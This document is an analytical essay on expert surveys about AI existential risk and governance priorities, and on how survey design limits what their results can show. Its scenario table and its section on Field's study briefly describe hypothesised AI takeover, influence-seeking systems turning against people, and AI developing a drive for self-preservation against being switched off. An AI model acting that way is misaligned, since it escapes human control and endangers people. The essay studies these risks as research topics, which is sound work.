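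This is a reasonable objection to demanding a detailed forecast from someone doing basic research. It is less convincing for a chip registry or a public campaign, which can do harm if one step goes wrong. Even the case for understanding depends on assumptions. Cotra compared AI developers to drivers in fog, with piles of gold around them and a cliff ahead. Clearing the fog would let them drive faster towards the gold, but she thought it worth doing because they would otherwise drive over the cliff. Her argument works only if the drivers turn away once they can see, and Siegel's example of early aviation gives reason to doubt this.

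### Later interviews

More recent interview studies cover related subjects, but not how governance staff think their own work would prevent a catastrophe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, at least 11 of them current or former research scientists at frontier AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how to govern it. This suggests that people who agree on a risk may still disagree about how to address it, although the interviewees were not policy specialists.

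For *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), researchers interviewed 24 experts familiar with AI policy, most of them in the United States, about a tool for scoring policy proposals. The experts checked whether the tool's criteria and priorities matched their understanding of each policy area. Such a tool can help people compare what proposals contain, but the interviews don't show what the experts expected those proposals to achieve. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a policy Delphi, a questionnaire that experts answer in several rounds, to study the future of European AI governance. In the first round, 31.8% of the experts cited the concentration of power in AI companies when asked about the risks of AI.

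McLean's results are best read as a record of early 2024. Most of his interviews took place within four months of the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when hopes for regulation were high. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how quickly governments lost interest. By early 2025 the summit series had become the "AI Action Summit", and US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris meeting that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. A participant who expected governments to require safety tests might have given a different answer a year later.

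By 2026 some writers thought extra effort would do more good in advocacy than in research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues this partly on the grounds that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. The essay also cites the Summit poll, so it isn't fully independent support for the poll's result. Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, adds that much of the important work took place out of public view, inside ministries and international bodies. Hardly any of McLean's participants worked in such places, so their answers are weak evidence of how government insiders expect to prevent a catastrophe.

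## How beliefs about risk relate to disagreement over goals

In McLean's interviews, Nora Belrose wanted more open-source AI because she feared permanent inequality more than an AI takeover. Specialists could settle many disputes like this by working out which danger is most likely. According to *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, someone who thinks AI will make human labour obsolete within a few years will want different policies from someone who thinks it might add half a percent to economic growth, and each will find the other's proposals bewildering. But people who expect the same catastrophe can also disagree about what would prevent it.

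### Three sources of disagreement

People may favour different goals because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which route would lead to it, or what anyone can change. A simple formula separates these. The expected reduction in risk from giving more money to a goal is:

P × (s₁ × c₁ + s₂ × c₂ + …)

P is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Each s is the share of that probability that comes from one route, such as a misaligned takeover or a war. Each c is the fraction of that route's risk that the money would remove.

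P multiplies everything else in this formula, so changing it doesn't change how the goals rank. Suppose half of the risk comes from misaligned takeover and half from human takeover. A grant for information security would remove 1% of each, while a grant for chip monitoring would remove 3% of the risk of misaligned takeover and none of the risk of human takeover. Chip monitoring would remove 1.5% of the total risk and information security would remove 1%, whether the total is 5% or 50%. Someone whose estimate of the total risk rises tenfold should be willing to spend more on both, but has no reason to switch between them.

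The overall probability does matter when a goal has serious downsides. A pause that removes a tenth of the risk would lower it by 5 percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 50%, but by only 0.1 points for someone who puts it at 1%. The person at 1% may well think this isn't worth delaying new medicines for years. The probability also affects how many resources AI should get compared with pandemics or global poverty, which was the subject of the polls of community leaders. People with very high estimates also often hold other beliefs, such as that alignment is extremely hard, that do change how they rank goals.

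Disagreement about what people can change is easy to overlook because most surveys of risk don't cover it. It also appears in the wider public debate. *The Stories We Govern By* compares rival camps by the futures they want and by how much control they think people have over AI risks.

### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports a short survey that comes close to separating likelihood from what people can change. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons:

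- **Too little research:** humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research.
- **Misalignment:** AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

For the question about research, respondents had to compare our future with that of a world that made a huge effort on safety. Bensinger's example was a world where ten thousand of the best researchers worked on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrived.

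Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley passed it to their colleagues. About 117 people received it in May 2021 and 44 responded, none of whom named DeepMind as their employer. One person gave ranges instead of single numbers, which leaves 43 usable pairs of answers. Bensinger published the individual answers, so readers can calculate separate averages for people who did only technical research and people who did only governance or strategy research.

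| Group | Too little research: mean | Median | Misalignment: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 26 technical researchers | 34% | 22.5% | 42% | 35% |
| 10 strategy researchers | 19% | 12% | 32% | 16.5% |

The technical researchers were more worried, partly because four of the 26 worked at MIRI and gave much higher answers than most. Without those four, the technical researchers' median for misalignment is still 30%, but their mean falls to 36%, only four points above the strategy researchers' mean. The strategy group had just ten people, so one respondent who answered 80% and 95% also has a large effect on its means.

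Five respondents put the risk from misalignment at exactly 50% but disagreed about how much research could reduce it. Their answers to the research question were 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. On the simplest reading, the respondent who answered 50% thought an enormous research effort would remove all of the danger, while the one who answered 10% thought it would remove only a fifth. Some of this spread comes from the wording, however. The respondent who answered 10% added that a narrower reading of the misalignment question would have lowered their 50% to about 15%.

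Respondents' comments suggest why research might not be enough. One who answered 20% and 50% thought work on deployment was very important but didn't count it as technical research. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, safe systems might always be less capable so that competition leads to disaster, or alignment might be impossible. Each reason supports a different goal. Safety standards with outside checks could help with careless developers, while addressing competition would require an agreement among rivals, and if alignment is impossible, the only remedy is not to build the systems.

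A researcher who answered 68% and 63% wrote that a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Readers also disagreed about what "drastically less" meant. Bensinger would have counted a 10% loss of the future's potential, but others took the phrase to mean losing most of it. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk like the one in his research question above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations did.

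These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because respondents gave them more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a 2023 follow-up, Bensinger argued that differences between such numbers matter mostly as a sign that people have different background models, which they should make explicit and discuss.

### Which route respondents expected

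Drawing out those models includes asking how people think a catastrophe would happen. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They had contacted 135 researchers, some independent and others at AI safety and governance organisations, so the response rate was 56%. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and said how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause, with a sixth option for anything else. The goals in the table are examples and weren't part of the survey.

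| Scenario | What happens | A goal that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Limits on training |
| Influence-seeking | Several systems that developers accidentally trained to seek influence turn against people once they are capable enough | Safety tests before deployment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence | Better human oversight |
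| War | People fight a catastrophic war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without AI | International agreements |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Information security |

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for the "other" option. Although the five medians were similar, individual respondents thought some scenarios were clearly more likely than others. Almost two-thirds gave a probability of 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

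Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also found that the typical answer was between 9 and 18 percentage points from the average, depending on the scenario. If respondents had formed six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option, the distance would have been about 28 points. Yet few respondents were sure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about a fair die).

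The scenarios people feared were only weakly related to their work. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the unpublished full paper, reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The post estimated the difference from the graphs at roughly 10% against 15%. This fits the idea that the dangers people expect influence which goals they choose, but their work could also influence which dangers they expect, since someone who spends years studying arms races may come to see war as more likely.

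Respondents' median estimate of the overall risk was 10%, and the mean was 23%. Both are lower than Bensinger's figures for misalignment alone, even though the scenario survey also counted war and misuse. Discussing the difference, Bensinger and one of that survey's organisers pointed out that only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in his survey. Bensinger noted that the multiple-choice list offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

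Respondents also estimated the risk if longtermists, effective altruists and members of the related rationality movement did no further work on AI, a question closer to what people can change. The median rose from 10% to about 25%, which would mean that future work prevents 60% of the risk. But the mean rose only from 23% to 32%, which would mean that it prevents just over a quarter. These answers concern all of the community's work together, so they don't show whether respondents would have put more money into treaties, security or technical research.

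### Why the likeliest route may not be the best one to work on

A reader complained that the scenario survey's definition of a catastrophe combined the dangers of too much AI and too little. For example, it covered a nuclear war that an aligned AI system could have prevented if someone had built one in time. A high estimate of the risk could therefore support either shutting down AI research or funding more of it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they hadn't intended to measure views on interventions. They wanted to know what respondents thought would have gone wrong if a catastrophe happened, and suggested that someone else could ask about remedies.

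To decide where to put money, a funder needs to know how much a grant would reduce each risk as well as how likely each risk is. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 4 points from superintelligence and 1 point from war. If a grant could remove either 1% of the superintelligence risk or 5% of the war risk, the first option would lower the total by 0.04 points and the second by 0.05. The grant would do more good if it went toward reducing the war risk, even though superintelligence is four times as likely to be the cause. This can happen when few people work on the less likely risk, or when governments already have institutions that could deal with it.

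A goal can also help with several routes at once. A project that removes 1% of the risk from every route is better than one that removes 4% of the risk from a route responsible for a fifth of the total, because the narrower project lowers the total by only 0.8%. A dispute about routes therefore affects the ranking of narrow goals, such as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, more than the ranking of broad ones.

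### AI as a tool or an agent

Some people doubt the whole list of scenarios because they don't expect AI systems to act against anyone's wishes. Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind this scepticism in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

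Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. He also asked how familiar respondents were with several concepts from machine learning and AI safety. Another question asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

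| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

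All of the averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others overstated the risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The tool view therefore includes beliefs about how a catastrophe could happen and what people could do to stop it. Someone may expect AI systems to misbehave but think that being able to switch them off is enough.

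These beliefs were related to how fast respondents wanted to build AGI, the closest Field came to asking about goals. Respondents who wanted to build it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement about turning systems off, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it. People may therefore disagree about a slowdown because they disagree about whether AI systems can be turned off. But Field didn't ask about compute governance, treaties or advocacy, and few of his respondents had likely worked on them.

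Some sceptical respondents still expected AI to do significant harm. One said the top misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society, such as rising inequality and false news. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. A person with either view could agree that people overstate catastrophic risks and still want strict regulation.

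### How much familiarity explains

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may stem more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

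The data only modestly support this. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The seven safety researchers, who learn these concepts through their work, could account for most of that correlation. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16. Worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse.

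Field ran a more direct test of the effect of reading. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and one was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Less than five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether years of study would change someone's mind, but the result gives campaigners little reason to expect that explaining the standard arguments will quickly win experts over.

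### The same risk and different goals

People who agree about everything else can still disagree about goals if they have different beliefs about what people can change. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and expect the same routes to it. They agree that a working system of chip monitoring would lower the risk to 12%, and that a law requiring safety tests would lower it to 16%. They have $10 million to spend on either compute governance, to develop the monitoring system, or advocacy for the law.

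Anna thinks $10 million would raise the chance of success by 1 percentage point for either advocacy or compute governance. Ben agrees about advocacy, but he doesn't think governments will accept inspections until voters demand them, so he expects the money to raise compute governance's chance by only 0.2 points.

| | Compute governance | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk if it succeeds | 8 points | 4 points |
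| Anna: expected reduction from $10 million | 8 × 1% = 0.08 points | 4 × 1% = 0.04 points |
| Ben: expected reduction from $10 million | 8 × 0.2% = 0.016 points | 4 × 1% = 0.04 points |

Anna ranks compute governance first and Ben ranks advocacy first. Bensinger's survey and the scenario survey would have missed this difference, because Anna and Ben would have given the same answers about the size and source of the risk. A survey of goals would have found the difference but not the reason for it. Debating whether the risk is 20% or 40% wouldn't help them agree. Ben would change his mind if he came to believe the money would raise the chance of a monitoring system by more than 0.5 points, so they should study whether governments would accept inspections without public pressure.

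### What would identify a crux

To show that a belief is a crux, a survey has to ask the same person three things:

- **Belief:** How likely is it that governments will accept chip inspections without public pressure?
- **Rating:** How much would you like the next $10 million to go to compute governance?
- **Change:** What would your rating be if you became confident that governments would accept inspections?

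Answers about beliefs and ratings can show that the two are correlated, but not whether changing a belief would change the rating. Suppose 40 of the 50 respondents who expect governments to accept inspections want to fund compute governance, and only 10 of the 50 who doubt it do. When asked, perhaps only eight of the 40 doubters who oppose funding would say they would support it if they lost their doubts. The others may have a different objection that often accompanies the doubt, such as a fear of giving governments too much control over computing.

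The 2026 Summit poll compared views about resources by AGI timelines, but it doesn't show whether people who expected AGI later would have wanted more work on misaligned AI if their timelines had shortened. The Rethink Priorities survey collected both beliefs and goal ratings from the same people, but none of the topics listed in its announcement covers how the ratings would change if those beliefs did. Analysts have proposed cruxes such as the pace of AI progress, but their proposals don't show which cruxes divide the people who rate the goals.

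People may also be wrong about how they would react to new evidence. Researchers could check by giving a random half of respondents strong evidence about a belief, then asking everyone to rate the goals. Field's reading test had a similar design but measured beliefs, not goals. It also illustrates a difficulty with this method, which is that researchers learn almost nothing about whether the ratings depend on a belief if the evidence barely changes that belief.

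A conversation can reveal more about a disagreement than a questionnaire because each person can correct the other's account. *LW4EA some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy* reposts one such attempt, in which one person wrote out another's model of how to have an impact, along with his own disagreements, and the other endorsed the wording of the cruxes as broadly accurate. This takes time and covers only two people, but it could supply good questions for a survey. Researchers would still have to limit the number of questions, since asking how each of 53 ratings would change if each of five beliefs changed would take 265. They could instead ask each person only about the few goals where their ratings differ most from other respondents' ratings.

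## What the samples and questions can and cannot show

A survey's percentages depend on who received the questions, who replied and what kind of answer the questions allowed. Two more surveys are useful for comparison, although neither covered a full list of governance goals. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how a blog's readers valued different kinds of grant. The GovAI survey by Schuett and colleagues is also useful here because *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) gives its full results and lists its weaknesses.

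| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders Forum, 2019 | 58 on the initial list | 33 | 57% | Percentages for causes, up to three picks for problems |
| Scenario survey, 2020 | 135 | 75 | 56% | Probabilities |
| *Existential risk from AI survey results*, 2021 | about 117 | 44 | 38% | Probabilities |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | 229 | 107 | 47% | Support for funding each of 53 goals |
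| *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% | Agreement with 50 statements |
| MCF pre-event poll, 2023 | 45 | 41 | 91% | Percentages for causes, agreement with statements |
| AI safety experts, 2023 | 54 | 19 | 35% | More or less outreach, with at most four answers of "much more" |
| MCF talent survey, 2024 | about 40 | 25 | about 63% | Percentages for causes, ratings from 1 to 7 |
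| *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* | Open call | 61, of which 50 usable | Unknown | Exchange rates between grants |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 515 | 53 | 10% | Separate ratings of importance and tractability |
| Summit, 2026 | Unknown | 59 published | Unknown | More or fewer resources, up to three picks |
| MacAskill's Summit survey, 2026 | Unknown | 16 | Unknown | Ranking of nine areas |

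### What the missing answers could change

Rethink Priorities invited 229 people to take its survey, and 107 answered. Suppose 75 of the respondents (70%) support funding a certain goal. If none of the 122 people who didn't answer support it, support among everyone invited is 75 / 229, or 33%. If all 122 do, it is (75 + 122) / 229, or 86%. The range is 53 percentage points wide because 53% of the people invited didn't answer. For the same reason, the range for any yes-or-no question is 9 points in the 2023 forum poll, 65 points in the poll of AI safety experts and 90 points in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

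Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. If their decision had nothing to do with their opinion of the goal, 70% is still the best estimate. That assumption is hard to defend for a long questionnaire, since someone who dislikes most of the goals has little reason to rate 53 of them. A more cautious assumption is that support among non-respondents is within 20 points of support among respondents, or between 50% and 90%. Support among everyone invited is then between 59% and 81%. Concluding that most of the invited people support the goal requires an even weaker assumption. A majority is 115 people, which is reached if at least 40 of the 122 non-respondents (33%) support the goal.

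Near-unanimous answers are much less vulnerable to nonresponse. In the GovAI survey, 50 of 51 respondents (98%) agreed that leading AI companies should have outsiders audit their models. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply disagreed, 54% of those invited would still support audits. But GovAI made 20 of its 50 statements optional, and the total number of ratings implies that only about 38 people rated each of these on average. The statement with the most disagreement was that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one. The published disagreement rate of 16.2% fits six people out of 37, so about 60% of the invited experts gave no opinion on that statement.

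Organisers can partly check for bias in who responded if they know something about everyone they invited. Rob Bensinger reported in *Existential risk from AI survey results* that 17 of his roughly 117 recipients (15%) worked at MIRI, as did five of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19%). These shares are close, but the other 17 respondents named no employer, so MIRI staff could have made up anywhere from 11% to 39% of all 44.

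When a survey has too many respondents from one group, organisers can give each of them less weight. The GovAI sample had 25 people from AI companies, 13 from universities and 13 from civil society. On a scale from −2 to +2, the three sectors' average agreement across all the statements was 1.54, 1.16 and 1.36 respectively. Giving the sectors equal weight lowers the overall average only from 1.39 to 1.35, so the large number of company employees hardly affects this average. Weighting can't correct for any difference in views between the academics who answered and those who didn't.

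### Why a high response rate isn't enough

The 2023 forum poll had the best response rate in the table. If 30 of its 41 respondents agreed with a statement, support among all 45 people invited would be between 67% and 76%. That range is narrow, but it describes only the people CEA had put on the list.

Bensinger's data show how much the list of people surveyed can affect the average. In a comment on his results, he gave the average estimate of the risk from misalignment as 80% for MIRI staff and about 28% for people who named another employer. With five MIRI staff among the 27 respondents, the combined average is 37%. If MIRI's share had been one in 43, as in the scenario survey, the combined average would have been 29%, with the same average in each group.

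GovAI's researchers acknowledged that their list was probably biased towards experts they knew, and suggested that later surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. If all 92 invited experts had answered and 90% had supported a practice, adding responses from 200 safety engineers, half of whom supported it, would have lowered overall support to 63%. The original survey would therefore have overstated support in the larger group by 27 points, despite a perfect response rate.

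A list of invitees can also favour particular answers. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs mainly from researchers who were first authors on important papers in each area, and told respondents to rate only areas they knew. This is a sensible way to find informed people, but it means that many of those who judged whether $10 million would lead to progress in an area might hope to receive some of the money.

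### How precise an average can be

The 2026 Summit poll gave misaligned AI an average of −0.14 on its scale from −2 to +2. The usual way to express the uncertainty in such an average is a 95% interval:

average ± 1.96 × s / √n

Here n is the number of answers and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average. If s was 1, which is plausible for this scale, the margin with 59 answers is 1.96 × 1 / √59, or about 0.26, and the interval for misaligned AI runs from about −0.40 to +0.12. This interval includes zero, so the poll is weak evidence that people like the respondents wanted less work on misaligned AI. It would exclude zero only if the standard deviation were below about 0.55. With s still at 1, the interval for human takeover runs from +0.52 to +1.04.

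The formula describes how much the average would vary if someone repeatedly drew 59 people at random from a very large population. Nobody drew the Summit's respondents at random, so the meaning of the interval depends on whom the reader wants to know about:

- **The 59 respondents.** There is no sampling error, because their average was −0.14.
- **Everyone at the Summit.** If there were 160 attendees, roughly the number in 2023, the 59 made up more than a third of them and the interval shrinks to between −0.34 and +0.06. This still assumes that the people who answered and agreed to publication were a random selection of attendees.
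- **The whole field.** The formula can't give an interval, because it leaves out the effect of the guest list, which critics of the Summit considered the main problem.

The interval still shows when chance alone could have moved an average across zero. The sign of such an average is weak evidence, and bias in who was invited makes it weaker.

When the same people rate two goals, the margin of error on the difference between the average scores depends on how correlated their answers are. Human takeover scored 0.27 points higher than "better futures". If the answers to the two questions were uncorrelated, the margin would be 0.36 points, and chance could explain the lead. If the correlation were 0.5, the margin would be about 0.26 points, and the lead would just exceed it. The averages alone don't show which correlation is closer to the truth.

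Small samples also make it hard to detect changes over time. Moss and Sleegers found only one statistically significant difference between the 2023 and 2024 forums on the AI questions, and warned that they could have detected only large differences. With 41 answers in one year, 25 in the next and an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 on the seven-point scale, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a real change of about one point, but could easily have missed a change of half a point.

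Testing many goals can also produce false differences. If two groups hold identical views on 50 statements, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will still find 2.5 differences on average. GovAI corrected for this and found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement, but that doesn't prove the sectors agreed. Company employees gave an average of 1.4 to the statement that developers should pause if they detect dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 among the others. On notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, company employees averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5. These disagreements would be important if they were real, but a sample of 51 is too small to show whether they are.

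Rankings are even less stable when few people rate each item. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied average importance by average tractability, each rated from 1 to 5, to get a "promise" score. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), but only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. One more importance rating of 3 would have lowered the average to 4.5 and the score to 19.13, dropping it to joint fourth. The fourth-placed area, oversight of AI agents, had nine raters for each question and is probably a safer choice than its rank suggests. O'Brien and colleagues advise reading the results as directional.

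### What each type of question can distinguish

| Format | What the respondent decides | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a statement | Whether something is a good idea | What they would give up for it |
| Support for funding | Whether money for a goal is welcome | Which goal they would fund first |
| More or less than now | The direction of change | The amount, and what they think the current level is |
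| Limited number of picks | Which few goals come first | How the rest compare |
| Ranking | The order | The size of the gaps |
| Importance and tractability | Whether the obstacle is low value or difficulty | How much money each goal should get |
| Exchange rate | How much of one thing is worth as much as another | How that changes as spending grows |

The GovAI survey illustrates the first format. A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, and 98% agreed with each of seven practices. Only 4.5% of ratings were disagreements. Respondents then suggested 50 more practices. The median time to finish was 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per rating, which is enough to recognise a reasonable idea but hardly enough to compare it with 49 others. GovAI's researchers suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. For example, they didn't state whether companies should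 adopt a practice now or only as they approach AGI. They saw the broad support as useful because they wanted a foundation for industry standards, but it is much less useful to a company that can do only five of the practices well.

O'Brien and colleagues asked more specific questions. They defined an area as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and as tractable if an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The separate ratings identified eight areas, including the security of the hardware supply chain, that respondents considered important but too difficult for a budget of that size. A single question about funding would not have shown this. But work that might prevent 101 deaths and work that might prevent extinction could both score 5 for importance,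 so the scale can't show which area matters more for existential risk.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both questions. This could happen without strong optimism, because respondents rated about ten areas each (546 assessments in total). Suppose that each area had only a 30% chance of getting such scores from a given respondent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten areas would get them is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so about 51 or 52 of the 53 respondents would score at least one area that highly, even though they rated most areas lower.

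Neither survey made respondents divide a fixed budget among the options. O'Brien and colleagues named a sum, but respondents could imagine a new $10 million for each of the 105 areas, or $1.05 billion in total. When good ideas don't compete for funding, a knowledgeable respondent can honestly approve of nearly all of them, and the scores bunch together at the top of the scale.

Answers to questions about "more" or "less" also depend on what respondents think the current level is. A reader commenting on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* pointed out that two leaders could agree on the ideal balance between talk and action but give opposite answers because they disagreed about the current one. The reader suggested describing five levels in writing and asking each leader to choose the best. For AI governance, one level might be "two teams work full-time on chip verification"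 and the next "ten teams". Two respondents who chose the same level would then clearly want the same thing.

Limiting the number of picks makes respondents prioritise, but the ranking depends on how the organisers divide the list. If respondents have three picks and 60% of them put advocacy first, a single entry for advocacy would take one place near the top. With separate entries for public, corporate and political advocacy, the same people could pick all three, and advocacy would take three places.

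The 2024 forum survey allows a rough comparison between rating items and dividing a budget, because the same 25 people did both. When Moss and Sleegers asked them to rate how valuable various personal traits would be in new recruits, every trait scored above the middle of the scale. When they were asked to divide financial resources among causes, AI received 26.8% and most of the smaller causes between 3% and 5%. The two questions covered different topics, so the format may not explain all of the contrast, but respondents couldn't give every cause an above-average share.

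The informal grantmaking survey asked respondents to value other things relative to one additional technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme. The median answer implied that one such researcher was worth the same as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. One commenter estimated that adding a person to such a programme cost only a fifth to a quarter of the rounded figure of $100,000. Another found it absurd that respondents had valued a five-point improvement in US AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a grantmaker or 32.5 good explanatory videos.

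This kind of argument is possible only when respondents give definite values. But readers disagreed about what a five-point improvement meant, even though the questionnaire defined it as moving the expected policy outcome from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes. The survey's author warned against treating the results as more than a very rough starting point.

### A question with a fixed budget

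A better survey question would make the goals compete, tell everyone how much money there is and ask for reasons. It could read:

> A funder will spend an extra $50 million on AI governance over the next two years. The list shows how much other funders already spend on each goal. Divide 100 points, each worth $500,000, among the ten goals, "another goal" and "save the money for later". Give your main reason for each allocation, including each zero.

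The total budget matters because a goal may be able to use only a limited amount of money. Suppose a respondent thinks chip verification is the best goal, but that the few suitable research teams could use only $10 million in two years. The respondent would give it all 100 points from a budget of $10 million, 20 points from $50 million and 2 points from $500 million. If the question doesn't state a total, three people with this opinion could give those three answers because they assumed different budgets. Showing current spending gives everyone the same starting point, and the option to save lets people say that none of the goals is a good use of money yet.

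In this invented example, three respondents would each have given all four goals the top rating on a five-point scale.

| Goal | Rating from each respondent | Points: first | Points: second | Points: third | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 5 | 70 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Chip verification | 5 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| International agreement | 5 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 18 |
| Public advocacy | 5 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 12 |

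The three respondents appear to agree completely in their ratings, but their points show that two would each spend most of the money on a different goal, while the third has no preference. The averages hide this difference because they are equal for security and verification, so organisers should publish the individual answers as well.

Reasons are most important when someone gives a goal zero points, because they might think the goal is harmful or only that it already has enough money. Organisers could offer a short list of reasons, such as "harmful", "enough money already", "unlikely to succeed" and "I don't know enough", with space for an explanation. Asking people to explain their largest allocations would show which theory of change they had in mind.

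The format doesn't suit a list of 53 goals, since an even split would give each goal fewer than two points. Respondents could first divide the points among five or six groups of goals, then divide the shares of their two largest groups among individual goals. This takes longer than ticking boxes, and some participants in the 2024 forum survey had already felt rushed, so organisers would have to ask fewer questions or give people more time. They would also have to keep the list and the total the same in later years, or a change in the points might only reflect a change in the question.

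Asking respondents to divide a budget among goals doesn't correct for missing answers or a narrow selection of invitees. It also can't show whether a goal works. If respondents give chip verification 35 points, the funder learns how they would spend the money, but not whether chip verification would lower the risk of a catastrophe. Respondents may share a mistaken assumption, and some may be deferring to a large funder's view.

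The written reasons at least help to identify such an assumption. Suppose most supporters of chip verification write that governments will accept inspections once reliable equipment exists. If governments refuse, money spent on this goal will fail to achieve its purpose, however many points the goal received. The organisers could ask everyone how likely it is that at least two governments will agree to a trial inspection within three years, and later compare the answers with what happened. Accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust these respondents about the early steps in the chain, but much less reason to trust them about the last step, from working inspections to a lower risk of catastrophe.
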